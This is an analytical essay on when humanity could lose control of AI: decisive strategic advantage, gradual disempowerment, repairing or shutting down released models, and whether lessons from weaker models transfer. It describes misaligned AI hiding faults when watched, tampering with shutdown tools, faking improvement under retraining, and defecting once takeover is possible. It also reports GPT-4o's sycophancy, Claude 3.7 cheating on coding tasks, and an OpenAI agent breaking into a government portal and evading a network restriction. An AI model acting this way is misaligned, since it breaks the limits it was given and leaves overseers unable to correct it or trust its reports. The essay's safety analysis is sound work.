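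An AI may also get only one try at taking over. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether its first attempt would therefore probably fail. Another answered that both sides in a war get only one chance, and one of them often wins. If people defeat one AI, they may still face another, so a failed takeover would end the danger only if people used the respite to change what they were building.

### How it compares with a launch

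Of the events considered so far, only gaining a DSA always puts everything at stake, because an AI with a DSA could by definition disempower humanity. Publishing a model can make it impossible to recall, but that model may be too weak to matter.

An AI first faces the conditions that matter once it has a way to take over that would work, even though its computers and daily work may be the same as the week before. It may not realise this at first. An AI that underestimates itself could go on behaving as it did when it was weaker, and people would learn little from that about what it will do once it works out its chances.

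People don't lose access to an AI the way they lose access to a probe at launch. On the day an AI gets a DSA, its developer can still send it instructions, retrain it or turn it off, and all of these may work, but only as long as the AI doesn't choose to prevent them. An AI can have a DSA without having escaped. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows the suggestions of an AI adviser that never leaves the company's control, while code the adviser wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects.

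A critical try need not be a point of no return. Before an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, V (people's best remaining chance of a good outcome) includes the chance of stopping it by force. Afterwards, V falls to roughly the chance that the AI won't choose to take over. If people have good reason to put that chance at 95%, V is still about 0.95 and they haven't lost much. If the evidence supports only 10%, they have passed a point of no return, even if the AI does nothing for another year.

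The comparison with a launch is weakest on timing, because people neither know nor choose the date of the first critical try. A probe team can do its final review just before launch. To do the same, a developer would have to start treating its models as possible critical tries well before it believed any of them could take over, and continue with each model it built or gave more power.

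## Losing control with no single event

An AI that gains the ability to take over gains it at some particular time, even if nobody can say when. But people could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. They might hand AI systems one job after another, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer change course. Looking back, nobody could point to a model that a company shouldn't have released or a test that it shouldn't have run.

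### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

Of Kokotajlo's three situations, the loss of control is least gradual in the one where a company has confined an AI and its rivals are about to release their own. Nobody knows how to align such an AI, and the company doesn't have enough time to convince its rivals of the danger. Kokotajlo thought it would already be too late, even if an AI then took years to conquer the world. People's chance to prevent the conquest ends at something like a deadline. If the company needs two years to convince its rivals and they need 18 months to finish, that deadline passed six months ago.

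Another scenario begins with weak, narrow AIs that spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than methods for aligning them. But so many people are making money from them that politicians can't slow development or keep AIs out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. People lose control gradually, because each business that comes to rely on AI adds a little to the opposition.

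In the remaining scenario, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Public debate becomes so tribal that no company or government will take AI risk seriously, because factions with more money and data hold their attention. This would probably be gradual too, though one bitter election could cause much of the damage at once.

Unlike a probe's builders, who can't reach the probe they want to repair, engineers in both gradual scenarios can still reach every AI system, but too few people want them to change these systems.

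Paul Christiano described a slow loss of this kind a year earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He noted that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure. Police can count reported crimes every day, so an AI can learn to bring the number down. Prevented crimes are much harder to measure, and the AI could reduce reports by discouraging people from making them. Similarly, investors might own ever larger fortunes on paper while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves.

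For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would again pursue something easy to measure. Christiano thought there might never be a "discrete point" at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, so someone could honestly argue that all was well. A state that slowed down would fall behind other states economically and militarily.

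### Why institutions might stop serving people

Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to people steering them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they think the larger reason is that these systems need people to work. That need has never gone away, so nobody has seen how an economy or a state behaves without it.

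In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to care what those people want. Competition makes this hard to stop, because a firm whose staff check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Young people also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer humans to hire.

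Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. AIs that write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers.

Governments need taxpayers, and also officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the policing, many more governments might resemble them. Citizens would also find it harder to protest, because the police could predict unrest and stop it early.

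A government could try to rescue the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would deal with poverty, but it would make citizens depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. They expect people who lose influence over the economy, culture or the state to lose influence over the other two more easily, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising.

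They distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but decide very little. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Early signs could be misleading. In a simplified projection they include, wages rise during the first years of automation, then collapse before AI can do every job.

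People as a whole could lose their influence this way even if no AI sought power and every AI did what its owner asked. That makes it different even from long-term correlation, in which separate AIs seize power years apart.

### Slow damage and a sudden shock

A gradual process may still end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

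Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and household devices give criminals a way into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrusted governments can't organise a joint response, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

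Everybody would remember the date of the blackout, but the date that matters for prevention comes earlier, while people can still repair the damage, because the same attack on a healthier society might have caused a terrible month and then a recovery. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. She leaves open where the critical level lies and how people could tell they were approaching it.

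Even after society becomes too fragile to survive such an attack, it may have time to recover. Suppose an attack of that size has a 5% chance of happening each year and repairs would take five years. If people start the repairs at once, the chance that the attack comes first is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). They have lost a good deal, but with a 77% chance of finishing in time, they haven't clearly passed a point of no return. If they do nothing, they have about an even chance of going 13 or 14 years without an attack, and may conclude from those years that they were never in danger.

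Christiano's essay includes a worse version, in which the shock isn't just bad luck. Some AI systems might have learned in training to seek influence, and they would behave well as long as that was the best way to get it. Eventually people might depend on so many automated systems that they couldn't recover if many failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then gain more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating. He expected the failure to come during a war or a natural disaster, when recovery would first become impossible. It might also be quiet. A general might find that the automated army ignored an order, and then that no order meant to fix the problem worked either.

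*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of ways AI could cause disaster, describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Yet its definition ends with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. The two claims can be consistent, because the final event has a date but may explain the outcome less well than the changes that built up before it.

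### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all humans would lose power this way if AI systems were well aligned. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. He agrees that most people might lose influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs. But he guesses that everyone losing influence, even with technical alignment solved, is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

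The point of no return therefore depends on who counts as "people". In Davidson's version, a clerk who has lost both her job and any real say in politics may have passed hers, while the owner of an AI company has more influence than ever. He might still be able to prevent the harm to her, but she can no longer make him.

Davidson also asks how the dozens of people who control the leading states and companies could lose power without noticing and agreeing to stop it. A reply to his post points out that the British government still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has very little say over them or the money, and his predecessors had a lot. Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power smoothly. Parliament's side rebelled against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. The decline looks gradual over several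 centuries, but it included particular fights that a king could have won. A slow loss of control to AI might also have turning points that can be dated, though they may look like ordinary politics when they happen.

Davidson also objects that a slow problem gives people years to study it, and that they could use AI to help them respond, so he suggests leaving much of the work until later. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the process would weaken the usual means of correcting course. Suppose that people have a 20% chance of choosing the right reform today and a 90% chance of getting it enacted, so they succeed 18% of the time. Ten years later, they might choose correctly 60% of the time. Waiting would be a mistake if their chance of getting the reform enacted had fallen to 20%, because they would then succeed only 12% of the time. If it had fallen only to 60%, they would succeed 36% of the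 time, and waiting would be the better choice.

Despite his doubts, Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of the danger. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down the risks. People come to think it's fine for AIs to spend resources on worthless projects of their own, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. He found this more plausible than he had expected. It closely resembles Kokotajlo's persuasion scenario, except that in Davidson's version people buy the tools that mislead them.

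The most recent criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they leave out people who fight back, such as the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, or unions in the creative industries that have gone on strike over AI. He expects some countries to resist more than others, and some trends to reverse.

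This objection is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect and that today's protests are too small to halt AI. But his objection weakens any claim that the decline must be smooth. He also thinks that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before such an AI exists.

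### Getting Claude out of the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some evidence of how quickly an institution can come to depend on an AI system. According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first approved for classified networks. Anthropic wanted to limit the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused to let a supplier restrict lawful uses.

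Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Fortune (2026) described Claude as already "widely embedded" in military and national security platforms. In March, some Pentagon users warned that replacing it could take 18 months, more than twice the time that had passed since the contract. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on it takes much longer.

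Officials who liked Claude had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, so 18 months may be too high. The case falls well short of a point of no return, since the government was willing to accept the disruption of removing a system it relied on. But the Pentagon was replacing one AI with another. Going back to working without any AI would presumably take longer, and a rival army that kept its own systems would have an advantage in the meantime.

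### Thresholds in a slow process

Christiano explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) how delegation to AI could become permanent. He imagined people handing their work to AI systems equivalent to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. Eventually nobody could undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

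Long before that, taking work back from AI might cost more than people would pay. Suppose a country must spend 2% of a year's income to take back each 1% of its work, and voters will accept a total cost of at most 20%. They would then accept a full reversal only while AI does 10% of the work or less. If AI's share starts at zero and rises by two points a year, it reaches that limit in year 5, though year 6 will look much like year 4.

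A frightening accident in year 7 might make voters willing to pay 40%. They would then have until year 10 to reverse course, so year 5 was a point of no return only if such an accident was unlikely. Christiano warned that people who are good at fixing small failures might never experience a medium-sized one that frightens them enough to act.

A single decision could also make reversal much harder. Jedlička uses railways as an example of lock-in, the process by which a choice becomes hard to reverse. Britain's competing companies laid tracks of different widths until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. A law that let AI systems own property might turn out to be a similar decision, although lawmakers might see it as a technical reform.

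Feedback can also create a threshold. Suppose a country's people have 100 points of influence if they decide everything and 0 if they decide nothing. Competition from AI takes away 3 points a year, while voting, striking and spending win back points equal to 6% of their remaining influence. At 50 points, the gains equal the losses. At 55 points, people win back 3.3 points a year, so their influence slowly grows.

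Now AI improves and the yearly loss rises to 3.6 points. The break-even level moves up to 60, and the same country starts to lose influence, at first by 0.3 points a year. The threshold has moved past its people before they have lost any influence. If they could regain 10 points through one great effort, such as a general strike, they could still get back to 60 until their influence fell to 50, after about 12 years. If they never make the effort, they have no influence left after about 43 years.

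The point of no return in this example is year 12. It is as definite as the moment when the falling ball becomes too fast for the net, but people could identify it only if they knew how much influence they had, how much of it they lost each year and how much a strike would achieve. The figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the real ones. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major business decisions that AI makes. They say that finding the thresholds still needs research.

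There may also be no threshold, as when V, people's best chance of a good outcome, falls steadily. Even if every institution has a sharp threshold, society as a whole may not. Suppose 200 institutions each reach a point where they can't realistically go back, and these dates are spread evenly over 20 years. The number of stuck institutions then rises by ten a year, and no year stands out. But if the institutions all rely on one another, the first few to get stuck may cause many others to get stuck soon afterwards.

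A gradual process can therefore have a point of no return. But the sharp thresholds in these examples depend on particular assumptions about costs and feedback, so such a process doesn't necessarily have one.

### How it compares with a launch

Gradual loss of control can end people's access to AI systems even while the systems stay within physical reach. An engineer may still be able to enter the server room when the minister who wants it closed can't get anyone to agree. Access would also end at different times in different places. A bank might still be able to go back to human staff several years after an army no longer could.

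People would meet the new conditions gradually, which should help them learn. But the early stages might mislead them, for example if wages rose for ten years and then collapsed. Eventually everything could be at stake, though no single step would put it all at risk. If one country lost control first, others could take warning, unless competition had already pushed them into the same position.

The biggest difference from a probe launch is that nobody chooses the date, or even knows it. A known launch date gives engineers a deadline for their tests and settles arguments, because on that day somebody has to say yes or no. A gradual handover to AI never forces that decision. An office replaces twenty clerks, an air force automates one kind of patrol, and each change can pass a sensible review without anyone reviewing their combined effect. People who warned about the combined effect in the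 early years would look wrong for a long time.

Governments could set their own checkpoints. For example, a law could require each ministry to work without AI for one week a year, and bar any ministry that failed from automating further. This would reveal lost skills while experienced staff were still around to teach them. The law would be less useful against a loss of political will, because a government that had come to rely on AI could repeal it.

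## Updating, withdrawing and shutting down a released system

A ministry that practises working without AI is preparing for a possible shutdown of its systems. The hosted models that most customers use today are technically easy to switch off or change. AI companies can therefore answer the comparison with a space-probe launch by saying that they can still repair what they have released. This is true of the models they have had to repair so far. Whether it would hold for a model that could do far more damage depends on what a repair requires.

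### The rollback of April 2025

A company can change a hosted model in several ways. The fastest is to edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged and takes effect with the model's next answer. The company can also roll the model back by replacing the current weights with an earlier version it has kept. Training the model further usually takes longer, because the company has to test the new version before releasing it.

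OpenAI used the two faster methods in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours to avoid destabilising the service. The rollback was complete about five days after the release began.

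The problem came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

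OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the sycophancy. The standard tests went well, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

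The rollback worked because the fault was easy to see and OpenAI still had a better version to restore. A subtler fault of the same kind could have lasted longer, since people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it. But the rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend.

### When users want to keep a model

Permanently withdrawing a model can be harder than correcting it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the old model as a companion, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

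Nobody thought GPT-4o was about to take over the world when OpenAI gave in, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model it believed to be dangerous. But it shows that some users will fight to keep a model even after its developer has replaced it with a stronger one. Earlier that year, OpenAI had noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than before. A model that is good at pleasing people may therefore gain more defenders than a better one that sometimes tells them they are wrong.

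Businesses have a different reason to object. A firm that has built a product on one model has to retest it with the next, and, as the Pentagon found with Claude, retraining staff can take much longer than changing the software. These costs usually grow as more people rely on the model. Withdrawing a model that might be unsafe is therefore cheapest early on, when the developer also has the least evidence that anything is wrong.

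### A strategy of catching and fixing

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic's Sam Bowman proposes deliberately relying on this kind of correction for early AGI, meaning systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert in at least some important fields. He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to know in advance whether a given training method will work, so he wants developers to put most of their effort into noticing when it has failed.

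Under his plan, a developer starts with a model that has learned from a lot of text, then trains it to be helpful, harmless and honest. The developer audits the model several times during training, for example by examining its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. Once the audits find no more warning signs, the developer releases the model and keeps monitoring it. If the developer keeps failing in the same way, it should change its plans.

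The bumpers are these audits and monitors. Bowman doesn't think any one of them would be reliable enough, but he expects about six good ones to suffice for early AGI. If they fail independently, six checks that each catch a misaligned model only 40% of the time would all miss it less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶).

The risk that remains after the checks depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose that 30% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that the checks catch 95% of those, and that aligned models always pass. Then about 2% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts go wrong, about 31% of the models that pass are misaligned. So someone who thinks alignment is very hard can agree with everything Bowman writes about the checks and still distrust a model that has passed them.

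Repeated attempts can also make the checks less reliable. When a developer changes its training in response to a warning sign, the change may remove the misalignment or only the sign. If this lowers the share of misaligned models that the checks catch from 95% to 50%, and 30% of attempts produce a misaligned model, about 18% of the models that pass are misaligned. Bowman acknowledges this problem. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times, but one with only two or three checks might be in trouble after a handful of attempts.

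He also wants researchers to test the checks by building a misaligned model that tries to get past them. If the model succeeds, the developer knows it has to improve the checks. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that the checks work, because there are many possible misaligned models the researchers haven't tried.

In a modest example from Bowman, Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed this by changing its training. As of 2025, he had seen almost no models with misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. In 2026, OpenAI's tests failed to catch problems with the long-running model, but staff caught them through monitoring, which is also part of Bowman's plan.

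Bowman concedes that developers will probably understand their models about as well as today's machine-learning engineers do, and much less well than aerospace engineers understand their craft. Yudkowsky would agree but, unlike Bowman, concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence under those conditions. They disagree less about early AGI than this suggests, since Bowman himself expects his two main assumptions to start failing once AIs reason much better than people.

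### What happened to Viking 1

Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander as his example of a correction that went wrong. Its engineers had foreseen that something might break after launch, so they built it to accept new software by radio. It left Earth in August 1975, landed on Mars in July 1976, and was still sending weather data and pictures six years later.

By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how the team tried to recondition them by draining them deeply. This worked for a time, but within four months one battery had lost 80% of the capacity it had regained. After a review in August, experts recommended, among other things, draining the batteries to a chosen voltage instead of for a fixed time. Engineers sent the lander a new charging program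 in November but never received the signal they were waiting for.

The lander's controllers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. Soon afterwards they realised that the new program had overwritten the lander's directions for pointing its antenna at Earth. They had to send another command to correct the mistake, but the lander needed a correctly pointed antenna to receive it.

The lander had been less vulnerable when both of its radio receivers worked. One had already failed, and the other worked only through the antenna that had to point at Earth. The mission could go on as before after the first receiver failed, but from then on, a single error in the pointing program could end all contact.

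In January 1982, to prepare for the loss of the second receiver, the team gave the lander a program that would start transmitting if about two months passed without a command from Earth. Those transmissions used the same antenna, so they were no help if the antenna pointed at the wrong part of the sky.

The engineers spent four months trying to recover the lander. They calculated where the antenna would point if the lander read the battery program as pointing directions, and found that it would face Earth only by luck on certain days. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts and at one stage sent 30 commands every 20 minutes. They also tried driving the antenna to the end of its range so that they would know its position again. None of this worked, and they ended the mission in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), from the NASA laboratory that ran the recovery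 effort, announced that engineers would still listen on 5 May in case the lander transmitted on its own.

Accounts differ on two details, neither of which affects Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky and NASA give the date as 11 November 1982, while Mudgway reports that the command went out on 19 November. Yudkowsky also writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the Viking orbiter, but the antenna was supposed to point at Earth, and controllers had switched the orbiter off in 1980.

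In *Irretrievability*, he uses the lander to support his comparison of the radio link to an airplane's wings, which counteract gravity but don't remove it. He imagines an engineer who boasts that software updates have made his probe accessible, and doubts that the engineer would have even a 10% chance of landing it.

Viking 1 is also an example in favour of repair after launch. Its main mission ended in November 1976, but the lander worked for six more years as engineers sent it new instructions to cope with worn parts. Its point of no return was the loss of the radio link, more than seven years after launch.

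A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the problem using control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats and autopilots. A system stays on course if its controller can correct errors faster than they build up. Viking 1 was lost when correction stopped. Mars Observer was lost because no sensor detected its fuel leak, so nobody tried to correct it. On this view, the value of being able to update a released system depends on how quickly and accurately people do it.

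I think the Viking example is less worrying for a hosted model when the failure is only an accident. If an update breaks the software that OpenAI uses to control a model, staff can still go to the computers and cut the power. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger if cutting the power wouldn't stop the system, either because it resists staff or because copies of it are running elsewhere.

### What a repair needs

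The ways in which people change, withdraw or shut down a running system are its correction channel. A correction channel is useful only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody notices that the system is doing something wrong.
2. Somebody who knows about it is able to act.
3. They are willing to act, despite the costs.
4. The change they make actually fixes the fault.
5. All of this happens before the harm becomes too great.

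OpenAI met these conditions with GPT-4o. The Viking team noticed the problem quickly and wanted to act, but no longer could. A 2026 case in Australia went wrong in other ways.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public models. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

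The model found a way to run commands on the server. It read internal files, credentials and statistics, and wrote files there, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anybody's medical records, which the government keeps on separate systems. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the site had repeatedly refused the agent, but it "didn't accept no for an answer". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

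The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them, and the table gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
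| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Neither the portal's owners nor OpenAI noticed the break-in when it happened. Albanese ordered an investigation into why the owners missed it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face breach in July led the company to look back through billions of training and test runs. If the agents had not breached Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned about the portal much later, or never.

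A developer's control over its own model doesn't let it repair damage on other organisations' computers. OpenAI could stop its model and restrict what it could reach, but only Services Australia could close the hole in the portal. For 83 days nobody told the agency about the hole, and by 12 August OpenAI knew about it but the agency did not.

OpenAI then took about four weeks to write to the agency. It emailed an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI offered a briefing and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI delayed because of reluctance, caution or a queue of similar cases.

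OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. It promised technical help and a task force with independent experts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company also says it added network restrictions and monitoring. How well these work is uncertain, because on 20 September another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access.

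The slow response did little damage because the agent was looking for an answer about skin medicines and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept its access. A slow response would matter more if the harm kept growing. If a harm doubled every ten days, it would grow by about 40% over the five days of the GPT-4o episode, but about 445-fold over the 88 days it took to confirm the hole in the portal. Whether people can repair a system therefore depends on how fast the harm grows and how quickly the organisations involved talk to each other, as well as on the system itself.

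Companies and governments can shorten those 88 days with little new science. They could agree in advance whom to contact at any hour and set a deadline for reporting. The first 54 days would be harder to shorten because somebody has to recognise one bad run among billions, but better monitoring should help.

### If the system resists correction

The faults in these cases did not change in response to attempts to repair them. GPT-4o didn't try to keep the weights that made it flatter users, and the Viking lander followed the wrong directions so exactly that engineers could calculate where its antenna would point. A capable misaligned system, by contrast, would have a reason to resist attempts to repair it.

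Such a system could interfere with every condition for a repair. It could hide problems by behaving well whenever it expected to be watched. It could tamper with the software people use to stop it, or make itself so useful that they hesitate to shut it down. If people retrained it, it might appear to improve while keeping its old goals. It could also wait until it could do great harm faster than people could respond. Bowman notes that, in several experiments, some uses of standard training methods have produced models that try to subvert human control.

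Six checks that fail independently are much safer than one, but a system that understood all six could look for behaviour that gets past all of them. Bowman doubts that an early AGI could manage this, because humans would check some of its work. It would also have to hide its intentions both in its written reasoning and in whatever researchers could read of its internal workings, even while they tried to provoke it. He is less confident about systems that reason much better than people about AI safety, which might find ways around the checks that no human tester had thought of.

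Cutting the power needs no cooperation from the model, so it is a better last resort than an update. Someone still has to decide in time that the danger justifies a shutdown. It also works only if that person can reach every computer running a copy, which is no longer possible once a developer has published the weights or the model has copied itself elsewhere.

Developers can make it harder for a model to resist shutdown by keeping more than one means of stopping it, on separate machines that it can't alter. Viking 1 had already lost its spare receiver before the fatal update. A company that noticed it had lost a backup means of shutdown could stop the model until the backup was restored. Regular drills in which staff shut the model down without warning would reveal broken equipment and unclear instructions.

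Drills provide less information about the model's own behaviour. A successful shutdown shows that the equipment works and that the model didn't prevent the shutdown that day. A weak model couldn't have prevented it, while a stronger one might repeatedly let staff shut it down if it expected them to switch it back on, and resist only when it had something to gain.

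## What earlier models can teach about the one that matters

Even if nobody could repair a very capable model after its release, its developer might get it right the first time by learning from weaker ones. AI companies release new models every few months, and the faults in each can help them improve the next. If those lessons carry over, developers get many tries at alignment, while a probe's builders get one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that none of these tries takes place under the conditions that matter most.

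### Learning by releasing

OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI says the case for this depends on how AI progresses. If AGI comes as a sudden jump, a company can only practise for it by treating weak models with more caution than they need. If progress is continuous, releasing models is good for safety, because the company can apply what it learns from each model to the next and everyone else gets time to adapt.

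OpenAI expects continuous progress. It noted that some people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety and others saw it as a chance to learn, depending on what they expected. It also warned that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Boaz Barak (2025), who works on alignment at OpenAI, made a fuller case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. His main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they treat something continuous as binary. AI overtakes people at different skills at different times, so he expects no single moment when it becomes superhuman. In hacking, it might match a top expert, then a top team, then the best that any country has, with a sizeable gap between these stages. Defenders and safety researchers would also become more capable by using AI.

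Barak expects bad tendencies to change just as gradually. To take over, a model would have to resist changes to its goals and pursue them covertly. If alignment work fails, he thinks these tendencies will grow from one model to the next, and people will see AI do increasing harm long before it could kill everyone. When a commenter compared takeover to a football team's first real match after training, Barak answered that there isn't one "Game Day", because models are already deployed. He accepts that people might explain the failures away and not learn in time, but says they would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

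The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins of 2026 support his prediction that failures would show early, because as far as anyone can tell the agents were far from able to take over the world. But OpenAI found out about the Medicare break-in only weeks later, and a company that notices a failure still has to draw the right lesson from it.

### The gap between Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares give their opposing argument on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has roughly these steps:

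1. At some point an AI, or several together, will be able to kill everyone. From then on, a bad enough failure of alignment leaves nobody to learn from it.
2. So when that point comes, all the evidence about alignment methods will be from AIs that couldn't kill everyone.
3. An AI that could do so is in a different situation from one that couldn't, and the difference may change how it behaves.
4. People will therefore be relying on methods that nobody has tested under the conditions in which they have to work.

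Barak accepts much of this. He agrees that if AI models were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all suddenly turned malicious, they could do unlimited damage, possibly including human extinction. The second step then follows almost by definition. The dispute is mainly about how large the difference in the third step is, and whether lessons from weaker AIs still apply despite it.

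Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a co-worker, Bob. Before making Bob the dictator of a country, people might make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so he has good reason to behave. As the country's real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. His good conduct in the town would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army, even if he hadn't changed.

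A developer could try to close this gap by making a weaker AI believe it has a chance to take over, then training it not to use that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests only an AI that people can fool. Being told about a weapon also differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead try to read the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and its mind might change a good deal as it became superintelligent or built smarter successors.

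They compare relying on such a theory to relying on Newton's physics. In their example, aliens promise Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have an enormous number of correct predictions to support their plan. The main warnings would be small discrepancies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would need extraordinary courage to refuse permission because of them. But Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail too.

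The example shows why we shouldn't count successes without asking where they came from. It also shows that a gap in a theory can leave traces in safe conditions, since astronomers could study Mercury without risk. For AI, it matters whether similar traces would appear and whether anybody would stop because of them.

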